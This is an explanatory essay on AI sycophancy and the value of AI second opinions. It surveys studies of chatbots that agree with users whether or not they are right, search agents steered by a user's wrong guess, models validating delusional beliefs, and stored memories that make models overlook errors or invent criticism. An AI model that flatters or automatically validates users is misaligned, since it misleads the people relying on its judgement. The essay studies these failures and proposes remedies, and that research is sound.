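In Chandra and colleagues' model, the bot looks at facts without regard to the user's view, then decides which to report. But a chatbot that searches for information may never find the facts that contradict the user. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that models could not rely on memory. They asked questions such as who wrote a certain set of tables, either without a suggested answer or with a wrong one: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

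With the wrong suggestion, the share of trials in which the search found any document supporting the correct answer fell by 41 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.5 points for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Accuracy fell by 42 and 43.5 points, respectively. The models often searched for the suggested name, and a keyword search for a name finds documents that mention it, so these drops need not reflect any tendency to please the user. Because the user had asked for a check, the finding and the citations could look like the result of one.

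Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened the opposing documents about as often as before, but accuracy still fell by 15 points for Haiku 4.5 and 21 points for GLM-5. The user's view seems to have affected how these two models used the evidence, not whether they found it. The documents were only about 17 words long and the search tool was crude, so the size of these effects on the open web is unknown.

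### How long real conversations last

One hundred rounds is far longer than a typical chat. Jain and colleagues cite an average of 2.5 turns in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations. Even three supportive replies would move Chandra and colleagues' undecided user only from 50 to 77 percent. If each reply had a ratio of 4, as the doctor assumed, three would move that user to 98 percent. The number of rounds therefore matters less than how much weight people give each reply.

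Some people do talk to chatbots for much longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but each person averaged about 250 conversations, and a belief can carry over from one to the next. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. That figure can't be used to estimate *π*, because it includes messages that only summarised what the user had said. The logs also come from people whose conversations had gone badly, most of them with GPT-4o, so they can't show how often long conversations lead to delusion.

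A much broader sample suggests that severe cases are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the user usually asked for validation, got it from the AI, and built on it, much as in the simulated loop. Outright fabrication was rare, users seldom tested their beliefs against reality, and in most of the patterns the distortion grew over the conversation. However, the AI often simply endorsed a belief with words such as "CONFIRMED", or claimed to know what another person was thinking, so much of what it supplied was not selected evidence.

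The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model also has no source of information except the bot. Adding impartial outside facts to the model could stop the drift. If the user is firmly convinced of the false side and the bot always picks true facts that support that view, it would take about seven outside facts for every five replies. If the bot always invents support, it would take five for every reply. In Anthropic's study, 22 percent of people asking for guidance mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The true share is probably higher, since people may not mention everyone they have asked, but those other sources may also have heard only the user's side.

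## Is an AI that has not heard the user's view independent?

If a user asks a neutral question without revealing their opinion, the chatbot will not echo that opinion unless it has stored notes that reveal it. But its answer may still agree with the user whether or not they are right, because the chatbot may have the same information or make the same mistakes.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the value of separate information. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the patients who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. If the doctor flags a patient and there is no AI verdict, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83 percent. But if the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor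 because both rely on one blood test, the chance is still 6.5 percent, even though the AI never heard the doctor's opinion.

### A common pool of clues

Amin and colleagues model this with a pool of clues about an unknown number. Each clue equals the true number plus a random error, which follows a bell curve and is unrelated to the errors in other clues. The person averages their clues to get an estimate *H*, and the AI averages its clues to get an estimate *A*. The *information overlap*, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

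Suppose the manager estimates that a project will take 8 weeks and asks an AI without mentioning that figure. The AI answers 9 weeks, but three-quarters of its clues come from documents the manager has already read. A manager who knows this can estimate what the AI's new clues suggest:

(*A* − *λH*) / (1 − *λ*) = (9 − 0.75 × 8) / 0.25 = 12 weeks.

The apparent near-agreement therefore hides new evidence that the project will take much longer. The manager should not simply switch to 12 weeks, because that figure is based on few clues, but it does show that the new information favors a longer estimate.

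Someone who neglects the overlap treats *A* as entirely new. They weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance and grows in proportion to the number of clues. If *μ*₀ is the person's starting guess and *τ*₀, *τ*H and *τ*A are the precisions of that guess, their own clues and the AI's estimate, their answer is

(*τ*₀*μ*₀ + *τ*H*H* + *τ*A*A*) / *T*, where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*H + *τ*A.

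They expect this answer to have an error variance of 1/*T*. Its real error variance is

1/*T* + 2*λτ*A/*T*².

The extra term is the cost of the overlap. It is zero when the AI's clues are all new.

### When a weak AI makes a person worse off

Amin and colleagues split the effect of consulting an AI into two parts. The added information is how much the AI's estimate would reduce the error of someone who used it perfectly. The behavioural penalty is the average squared distance between the answer that perfect use would produce and the answer the person gives. If the penalty is larger than the added information, the person would have done better without the AI.

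The table applies their formulas to a manager who has ten equally good clues and no other basis for an estimate. The manager already knows three-quarters of the AI's clues but treats them all as new. The figures are error variances, scaled so that the manager's error variance without the AI is 100.

| Clues the AI has | Error the manager expects | Actual error | Error with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
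| 4 (3 already known) | 71 | 102 | 97 |
| 8 (6 already known) | 56 | 93 | 92 |
| 12 (9 already known) | 45 | 83 | 81 |

With the weakest AI, the manager becomes slightly less accurate and much more confident. The one new clue improves the estimate, but counting the three old ones twice does more harm. With the stronger AIs, the estimate improves but the overconfidence grows, with the real error rising from 1.4 times what the manager expects in the first row to 1.8 times in the last. A more capable AI can therefore improve someone's decisions while making them underestimate their likely error even more.

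Amin and colleagues prove that an AI of any strength helps a person who neglects the overlap if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if

*τ*A > (*τ*₀ + *τ*H)(2*λ* − 1).

For this manager, the AI needs more than five clues. Once it has more than about 12, its estimate alone is more accurate than the manager's combination of the two estimates. Someone who handled the overlap correctly would never lose accuracy by combining them.

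Newer AI models may not reduce the overlap. If a better model draws more clues at random from the same accessible pool, the share that the person already knows stays about the same. That share could fall if the AI gained access to something new, such as a patient's full medical record. The doctor who types a few findings into a chatbot already knows every fact it has about the patient, although the chatbot may know more about the diseases that could cause those findings.

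### Radiologists reading the same X-ray as an AI

The person in this model gives the AI's estimate the weight its accuracy deserves, and errs only by ignoring the overlap. Real experts also make other mistakes, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients from a pool of 324. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray, and in some cases also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier published in 2019 that gives a probability for each condition. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

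CheXpert was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants. Its predictions moved their answers about 18 percent closer to its own, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which CheXpert lacked, reduced the participants' error by 4 percent.

The average includes both gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain. Extra information cannot reduce the average accuracy of someone who uses it correctly, so the losses are evidence that the radiologists used it incorrectly.

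To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI. They described the final assessment as

log final odds = *b* × log LR(AI) + *d* × log own odds,

where LR(AI) is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction. Someone who uses the AI perfectly has *b* = *d* = 1 and works out that ratio after allowing for what they have already seen in the X-ray. The researchers also tried a version in which radiologists ignored the overlap and treated the AI's prediction as independent. It fitted the data far better than the versions that allowed for the overlap. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's prediction and 0.88 for the radiologist's own assessment, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight as well as treating it as independent.

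Treating the AI's prediction as independent can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray makes the radiologist 60 percent sure that this patient has it. The AI's estimate is 30 percent. Because that is three times the usual rate, it looks like support, and a radiologist who treated it as independent evidence would become 85 percent sure. With the estimated weights, they would become 67 percent sure. But the AI's estimate already takes the same shadow into account and is lower than the radiologist's, so it may well be a reason to become less sure.

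For 22.5 percent of the assessments made without AI, ignoring the overlap would have meant adjusting the assessment in the wrong direction. In these cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perfect use of the prediction would have reduced the error by 0.085.

This evidence is strong but indirect, because the researchers inferred the radiologists' reasoning from the formula that best fitted their answers. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis. Results varied among the radiologists, and 48 percent of them did better on average with the AI. Their training materials had at least made the shared source clear by explaining that the AI used only the X-ray.

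### When doctors know that the AI has already used a test

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested the same mistake more directly by controlling the overlap. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. In the last three cases, physicians saw a urine dipstick result and the result of an imaginary AI tool. The two results always agreed. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the AI had not used the dipstick result. They told the other group that it had, and repeated this on every decision screen.

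If the AI has already used the dipstick result, seeing that result again adds little or nothing. By Bayes' rule, physicians in that group should have changed their estimates by 7.3 percentage points less than the other group. Instead, the two groups changed theirs by almost the same amount, and the margin of error ruled out a difference of more than about 3 points.

By these estimates, when both results were positive and the AI had already used the dipstick, the average response would take a physician from 50 to 76 percent sure of an infection. Bayes' rule justified only 71 percent, assuming that the AI had made full use of the dipstick. When the results were independent, the average response was much the same and would take a physician to 75 percent, although 81 percent was justified.

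Physicians were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a positive AI result with a redundant positive dipstick than after an equally informative AI result alone.

Like the radiologists, these physicians were wary of AI. In the earlier cases, where each physician saw only one kind of result, they changed their estimates 41 percent less after an AI result than after a dipstick result with the same stated accuracy. About a third largely ignored the AI. Such distrust limits the unwarranted confidence an AI can create, but it does not help people distinguish new evidence from old. In both studies the experts knew what information the AI had used, but chatbot users often do not.

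### False confirmation and the medical second opinion

A *false confirmation* occurs when a person is wrong and an AI agrees. It is central to a dispute in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* about AI second opinions. *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2025) summarises the dispute. Kempt and Nagel accept an AI's opinion as the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the physician's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether the AI agrees or not.

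The answer depends largely on how often the AI shares the doctor's mistakes. The table compares two AIs that have not heard the doctor's view. The doctor diagnoses 70 percent of patients correctly, each AI diagnoses 80 percent correctly, and there are only two possible diagnoses.

| | AI with independent errors | AI that shares many of the doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI is wrong when the doctor is wrong | 20% | 60% |
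| False confirmations, as a share of all patients | 6% | 18% |
| Share of agreements that are false confirmations | 10% | 21% |
| Disagreements, as a share of all patients | 38% | 14% |
| Share of the doctor's mistakes that the AI disputes | 80% | 40% |

An accuracy score would not distinguish these AIs, because they are equally accurate. A doctor who judges advisors by how often they agree would prefer the second.

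Kempt and Nagel's rule sends disagreements to another human, where a scarce human opinion is most useful. Even if errors are independent, the doctor is wrong in 63 percent of disagreements. But the rule misses every false confirmation, which affects 18 patients in every 100 if errors overlap as in the last column. Under Jongsma and Sand's rule, a second doctor could catch those errors. That takes far more human time, though, and a second doctor who reads the same notes may make the same mistake, as the fingerprint examiners in the Mayfield case did.

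False confirmations are harder to detect than disagreements because they look exactly like correct ones. A doctor knows immediately that at least one of two conflicting opinions is wrong, but nothing about agreement prompts the doctor to order another test, so a mistake may come to light only if the patient fails to recover. Doctors who rarely learn about false confirmations will also find it hard to estimate how common they are.

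Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from simulations that false confirmations are likely to be pervasive in clinical practice. Simulation results depend on the error rates researchers assume, so they cannot establish how common the problem is in real clinics. Rosenbacke and colleagues also advise physicians to decide before consulting the AI. Deciding first protects the physician's judgement from the AI's influence, but it does not give the AI different evidence or different weaknesses.

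### Whether asking several models helps

Someone who distrusts one chatbot's agreement might ask several others. If the models made mistakes independently, a unanimous answer would be very strong evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven companies. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 human readers as correct.

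The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Clemen and Winkler's formula for dependent advisors then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

so the nine models provided about two independent votes' worth of information. However many similar models joined the panel, the total could not exceed about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent models with the same individual error patterns reached about 94 percent. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this gap.

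All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them (9.1 percent). If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority answer was right only 63.1 percent of the time when any model gave a different answer.

Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation.

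Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most humans happened to read differently. But even on sentences where at least 80 percent of the human readers agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes. They were worth 1.99 on a separate test, in which they chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was set in advance.

Larger and newer comparisons had similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on three tests of the same kind and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude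 Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and gave the same wrong answer to ten, about twice as many as expected by chance. Both models also tended to repeat these shared mistakes when asked again, so asking each model several times would not reliably expose them.

Whether a panel is useful depends on the alternative. A vote among 15 models on Colombian law was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. But users often don't know which model is best for their question. In the main test, Kohli's nine models were right 67.5 percent of the time on average, so the majority vote was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a model picked at random.

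A weaker model that makes different mistakes can add more to a panel than another strong one. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models. In each panel, they replaced one or two models ranked among the top six with models ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were slightly more accurate, and 25 to 56 percent more diverse on a measure of how much their members' mistakes differed. The researchers needed questions with known answers to find these replacements.

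For the doctor with the gout patient, a second chatbot adds some evidence, but less than it appears to. Suppose the doctor is 70 percent sure it's gout and asks two chatbots neutral questions, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If both say "gout" and their errors are independent of each other and of the doctor's, the doctor should be 97 percent sure. If the chatbots' errors have the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found, the doctor should be 94 percent sure, up from 90 percent after one chatbot. Even 94 percent is too high if the chatbots share the doctor's errors, which is a risk when they have only the doctor's typed findings.

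## How can someone get a real second opinion from an AI?

The easiest remedy to try is a warning that a chatbot may agree with users whether or not they are right, so that they could discount its agreement. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. For a third group, the banner added that it may "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and for a fourth it also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

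The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both stronger warnings slightly lowered how objective people rated the chatbot (by 0.11 standard deviations) and how much they felt in the right (by 0.08 or 0.09), but only the drop in objectivity was statistically significant. People who saw these warnings also trusted the chatbot less, but they were not significantly more willing to make amends. A somewhat larger benefit remains possible, because the margin of error for feeling in the right includes a drop of about 0.2.

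Someone who reads such a warning still does not know how often the chatbot agrees automatically or whether it did so this time. Other remedies reduce automatic agreement by changing how the user gets the answer.

### What the first opinion does to a human reviewer

Hospitals can hide the first opinion from the person who gives the second. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial of what happens when that person sees it. In the trial, 149 specialists diagnosed skin biopsies on a scale from benign to invasive melanoma, then diagnosed the same slides again at least a year later. For a random subset, the researchers showed them another specialist's real diagnosis the second time, always one that was more or less severe than their own earlier one.

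Specialists who saw a more severe earlier diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to make their own more severe as those who saw none. Those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to make theirs milder. The effect was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them, and it led some to abandon correct diagnoses. Most of the specialists still preferred to know the first diagnosis, and *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* reports that they usually do in ordinary practice. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) quotes the researchers' advice to hide the first diagnosis whenever the goal is an independent one.

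English breast-screening records suggest that an echo can also prevent further review. Disagreements between the two readers went to arbitration, so a case could miss that step if the second reader echoed the first. This applied mainly to decisions to recall a woman. Cooper and colleagues found that when the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding that decision from the second reader made almost no difference.

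An independent reviewer also raises more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers judged separately. The second reader recalled 612 women whom the first had not, and 82 of them (13 percent) had cancer, compared with 21 percent of the women the first reader recalled. Someone who asks an AI without revealing their own view can likewise expect more disagreement, some of it mistaken.

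### Asking without giving the view away

The simplest change is to ask a question instead of making a statement. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and reworded each as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the versions, and two AI graders scored the replies for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to the other wordings scored 24 percentage points higher on average. Scores also rose with the user's apparent certainty.

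Dubois and colleagues then tried rewording the statements. The best method used one model to turn the statement into a question and a second model to answer only that question. Using a single model to rewrite the statement and then answer, with the original still in its input, helped less. Both methods worked better than telling a model to reply "without being sycophantic". This ranking makes sense, because the second model never received the user's view and so could not echo it. But the questions had no clear answers, so the lower scores show only that replies became less affirming, not that they became more accurate.

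Asking a question does not help if the question still reveals the user's opinion. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only yes or no answers. Adding a stated preference, as in "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", raised agreement by 24 points on average compared with "Is Willow the better choice?", and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models agreed less often when the user ended with "right?", but these same models agreed more often when the user stated a preference. A user who tests a chatbot with "right?" and sees it disagree could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe to mention an opinion.

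Even a neutral question can lead a model to say yes if it names only one option. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Willow?" or the same question about Luna, models said yes 71 percent of the time on average. They must often have approved both names, so a yes meant only that the name was good enough. When the prompt listed both names and asked whether one was the better choice, they said yes only 31 percent of the time. "Could this be gout?" has the same weakness, because the answer could be yes for several diagnoses.

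Attributing the view to somebody else does not stop it from influencing the answer either. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a suggested answer. Crediting a wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. Introducing it with "We think the answer is", which presents the view as shared with the model, lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28 percent. Crediting the answer to ChatGPT also lowered accuracy, but by less than crediting it to a human source.

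Someone who wants an AI to judge particular answers can list several without saying which is theirs. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and Khashabi in which models were less sycophantic when the exchange was framed as an evaluation task than as conversational feedback.

People's beliefs also affect which questions they think to ask. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, then write a search query about it. People who thought it was healthy tended to ask about benefits, while those who thought it was harmful tended to ask about risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8 percent said they were trying to confirm their belief.

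Such queries contain no stated opinion, but they still affect what people conclude. In another of the 21 studies, 774 people read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their queries, by about half a standard deviation on three of the four topics, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

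Leung and Urminsky also tested ways to counter this. A second search did not help, though that study had only 130 participants. In a study of caffeine, asking people beforehand to imagine what the opposite query would have led them to believe cut the gap between the two groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. In a third test, a chatbot told to give balanced answers moved people's beliefs more than one that answered narrowly, and users found it just as useful. None of these tests had a correct answer, so although people took in more of the other side, we can't tell whether they ended up nearer the truth.

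For the doctor with the gout patient, a better question would be "What could cause these findings, and how likely is each cause?" It would also help to include findings that do not fit gout, and to paste in the original notes or a photograph instead of a summary written with gout in mind. The originals may contain a detail that the doctor overlooked, which even a carefully worded question would leave out.

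The doctor should ask in a new session with the memory feature switched off, because a stored diagnosis can reveal the doctor's view. Memories can also distort an answer even when they contain no opinion on the subject. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models write notes after conversations in which a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. With those notes loaded in a later session, Claude Opus 4.7 missed 21.8 percent of the errors in the user's mathematics, compared with 15.6 percent without the notes.

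### One case asked twice

Suppose the doctor, who is 70 percent sure of gout, types "I think this is gout, am I right?" into one session and a neutral question into another. As before, the chatbot's own judgement is right 80 percent of the time, and when it knows the doctor's view, it automatically agrees in 60 percent of cases. The table shows how sure of gout the doctor should be after each answer. In the right-hand column, the chatbot is equally accurate overall but is wrong in 60 percent of the cases the doctor gets wrong, as might happen if it has only the doctor's summary.

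| Chatbot's answer | Errors independent of the doctor's | Many errors shared with the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| "Gout", view withheld | 90% | 79% |
| "Gout", view revealed | 76% | 73% |
| Another diagnosis, view withheld or revealed | 37% | 14% |

When a doctor withholds their view, a chatbot's agreement becomes much more informative if the chatbot has its own evidence, but only a little more informative if it shares the doctor's errors. If the doctor words the question perfectly but types in the same selective summary, the larger part of the problem remains.

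Suppose the doctor has both answers, and the chatbot's underlying judgement was the same in both sessions. If the neutral question produced "infected joint" and the revealing one produced "gout", the doctor should stay 37 percent sure of gout, or 14 percent if the errors overlap. The switch to "gout" has a likelihood ratio of 1, because in this example the chatbot switches to the doctor's view 60 percent of the time whether or not the patient has gout. If both sessions produced "gout", the doctor should be 90 percent sure, the same as after the neutral question alone.

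The blind answer therefore replaces the one the AI gave after hearing the person's opinion. Someone who has already shared it can start again in a fresh session and ignore the first reply, except for any reasons in it that they can check.

Asking twice also lets the doctor estimate the automatic-agreement rate, even without ever learning the true diagnoses. The doctor collects cases where the blind answer differed from their own, then reveals their view in a separate session and counts how often the chatbot switches. If it switches in 12 of 20 cases, the rate is about 0.6. The second message must add only the doctor's opinion, because new findings could justify a change. Some answers also vary by chance, so the doctor should repeat the blind question a few times to see how often the answer changes when no opinion is given.

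An expert's reasoning can improve the AI's answer, as it did in the hospital cases that Lopez and colleagues tested, and withholding the view gives up that possible improvement. The doctor can get both an independent answer and a better-informed one by asking first without giving a view, then sharing everything. The later answer may be the better guide to treatment, but the doctor should not count it as another independent opinion in favor of gout.

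### Deciding first, then comparing

These methods don't work well unless the user knows what they thought beforehand. A doctor who writes "gout, 70 percent" on paper before opening the chatbot can see later whether their confidence has risen to 90, and whether the answer justified the increase. They can also write down in advance how much each possible answer should change their confidence. They should keep the note out of the chat so the AI doesn't echo it, especially since people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to disclose their conclusion.

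Deciding first also has a drawback, because people tend to favour their own answer, as the "blindfold" experiments showed. Evidence from AI advice suggests the same. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time.

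Berger and colleagues propose taking that choice away from the first person. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also judges without AI advice, decides between them.

The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice using more than 41,000 human judgements. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI was right, the tree did about 10 points better than AI advice, because the second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disputes. When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse, because the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time, whereas people who received the AI's advice directly kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. The tree was more accurate overall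 because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

The tree also needs more human work, since a second person had to step in for 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. But across six datasets, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements than a majority vote of humans alone, and accuracy up to 10 points higher.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by pairing judgements that people had already made without AI help, rather than running it live. They also did not test sycophantic chatbots, so their comparison supports keeping the two judgements apart but does not show how much damage an echo would do.

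The gout example gives an idea of that damage. If all errors are independent, people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, the tree's accuracy is

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disputes that the second person settles correctly. With doctors who are right 70 percent of the time and a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time, the tree gives the right answer for 82.6 percent of patients. If the first doctor tells the chatbot their view and it automatically agrees 60 percent of the time, accuracy falls to 75 percent. The share of cases that need a second doctor also falls, from 38 to 15 percent, which a clinic could mistake for an improvement.

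Shared errors also make the tree less accurate. If the chatbot is wrong in 60 percent of the cases that the first doctor gets wrong, and the second doctor still settles 70 percent of disputes correctly, the tree is right for about 78 percent of patients, slightly below the 80 percent that the chatbot would get right alone.

### Objections on demand

Users can also ask for the best case against their view. Chatbots tend to offer more points for the user's view than against it, and asking can bring up opposing points they left out. If the chatbot tells the doctor that a recent cut on the toe would point to an infection, the doctor can look for a cut.

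But the existence of objections from a chatbot is only weak evidence that a view is wrong, because a capable model can write a fluent case against almost anything. Suppose it objects automatically 90 percent of the time and otherwise reports its own judgement, which is right 80 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic as for automatic agreement, an objection should lower the doctor's confidence in gout only from 70 to 69 percent. If the chatbot instead replies that it can find no good case against gout, the doctor should be 90 percent sure, because that reply can only come from the chatbot's own judgement.

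Liang and colleagues' experiments show how easily criticism loses its value. They had models write notes after conversations in which a user described a setback, such as a failed exam, and complained that earlier feedback had been reassuring instead of correct. When the models judged 40 sound arguments in later sessions, they asserted flaws in at most 4 percent of them without the notes, but four of the five Claude models did so in 46 to 65 percent with the notes. A direct request for criticism could well have a similar effect, although the models here were responding to a remembered complaint.

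Without any notes, Claude Fable 5 caught about 81 percent of flawed arguments in a separate test and criticised at most 4 percent of sound ones, so it was roughly 20 or more times as likely to criticise a flawed argument as a sound one. With the notes, it criticised 54 percent of sound arguments, so even if it had caught every flawed one, it would have been at most 1.9 times as likely to criticise a flawed argument. Someone who thought an argument equally likely to be sound or flawed should therefore become at least 95 percent sure of a flaw after criticism made without the notes, but at most 65 percent sure after criticism made with them.

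A user can make forced criticism more informative by asking for it against each possible answer. The doctor could ask for the strongest case against gout in one session and against an infected joint in another. If both replies are equally convincing, they show only that the chatbot argues well. The doctor learns something about the cause of the toe's symptoms if one reply depends on facts about this patient and the other only on general possibilities.

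### Looking for a result that would count against the view

Asking "What would show that this is not gout?" reveals the doctor's view, but that matters less here because the evidence will come from a test, not from the chatbot's opinion. The chatbot might suggest drawing fluid from the joint and testing it for crystals and bacteria, and the result won't depend on what the doctor typed.

A good test would probably give a different result if the view were wrong. Asking whether the toe hurts doesn't help, since it would hurt with either gout or an infection. A chatbot that favours the user's side could suggest several useless tests like this, and passing them all would feel like strong confirmation. To guard against this, the doctor can ask, before seeing any results, what result each possible diagnosis predicts.

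Looking for counterexamples to one guess can also be too narrow. In the number-rule experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, sets of numbers chosen at random, regardless of the user's guess, helped more people than sets chosen to contradict it. The manager who expects a project to take 8 weeks could therefore pull the records of the last ten similar projects instead of asking the chatbot for one that ran late. The chatbot could surely find an example of a late project or an on-time one, depending on which the manager requested.

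Many questions can't be checked against a laboratory test or company records. When someone asks an AI who was in the wrong in a quarrel, it has only that person's account, even if they phrase the question neutrally or ask for criticism. They can ask what the other person might know that they don't, but the chatbot can only guess, and they would have to ask the other person to find out.
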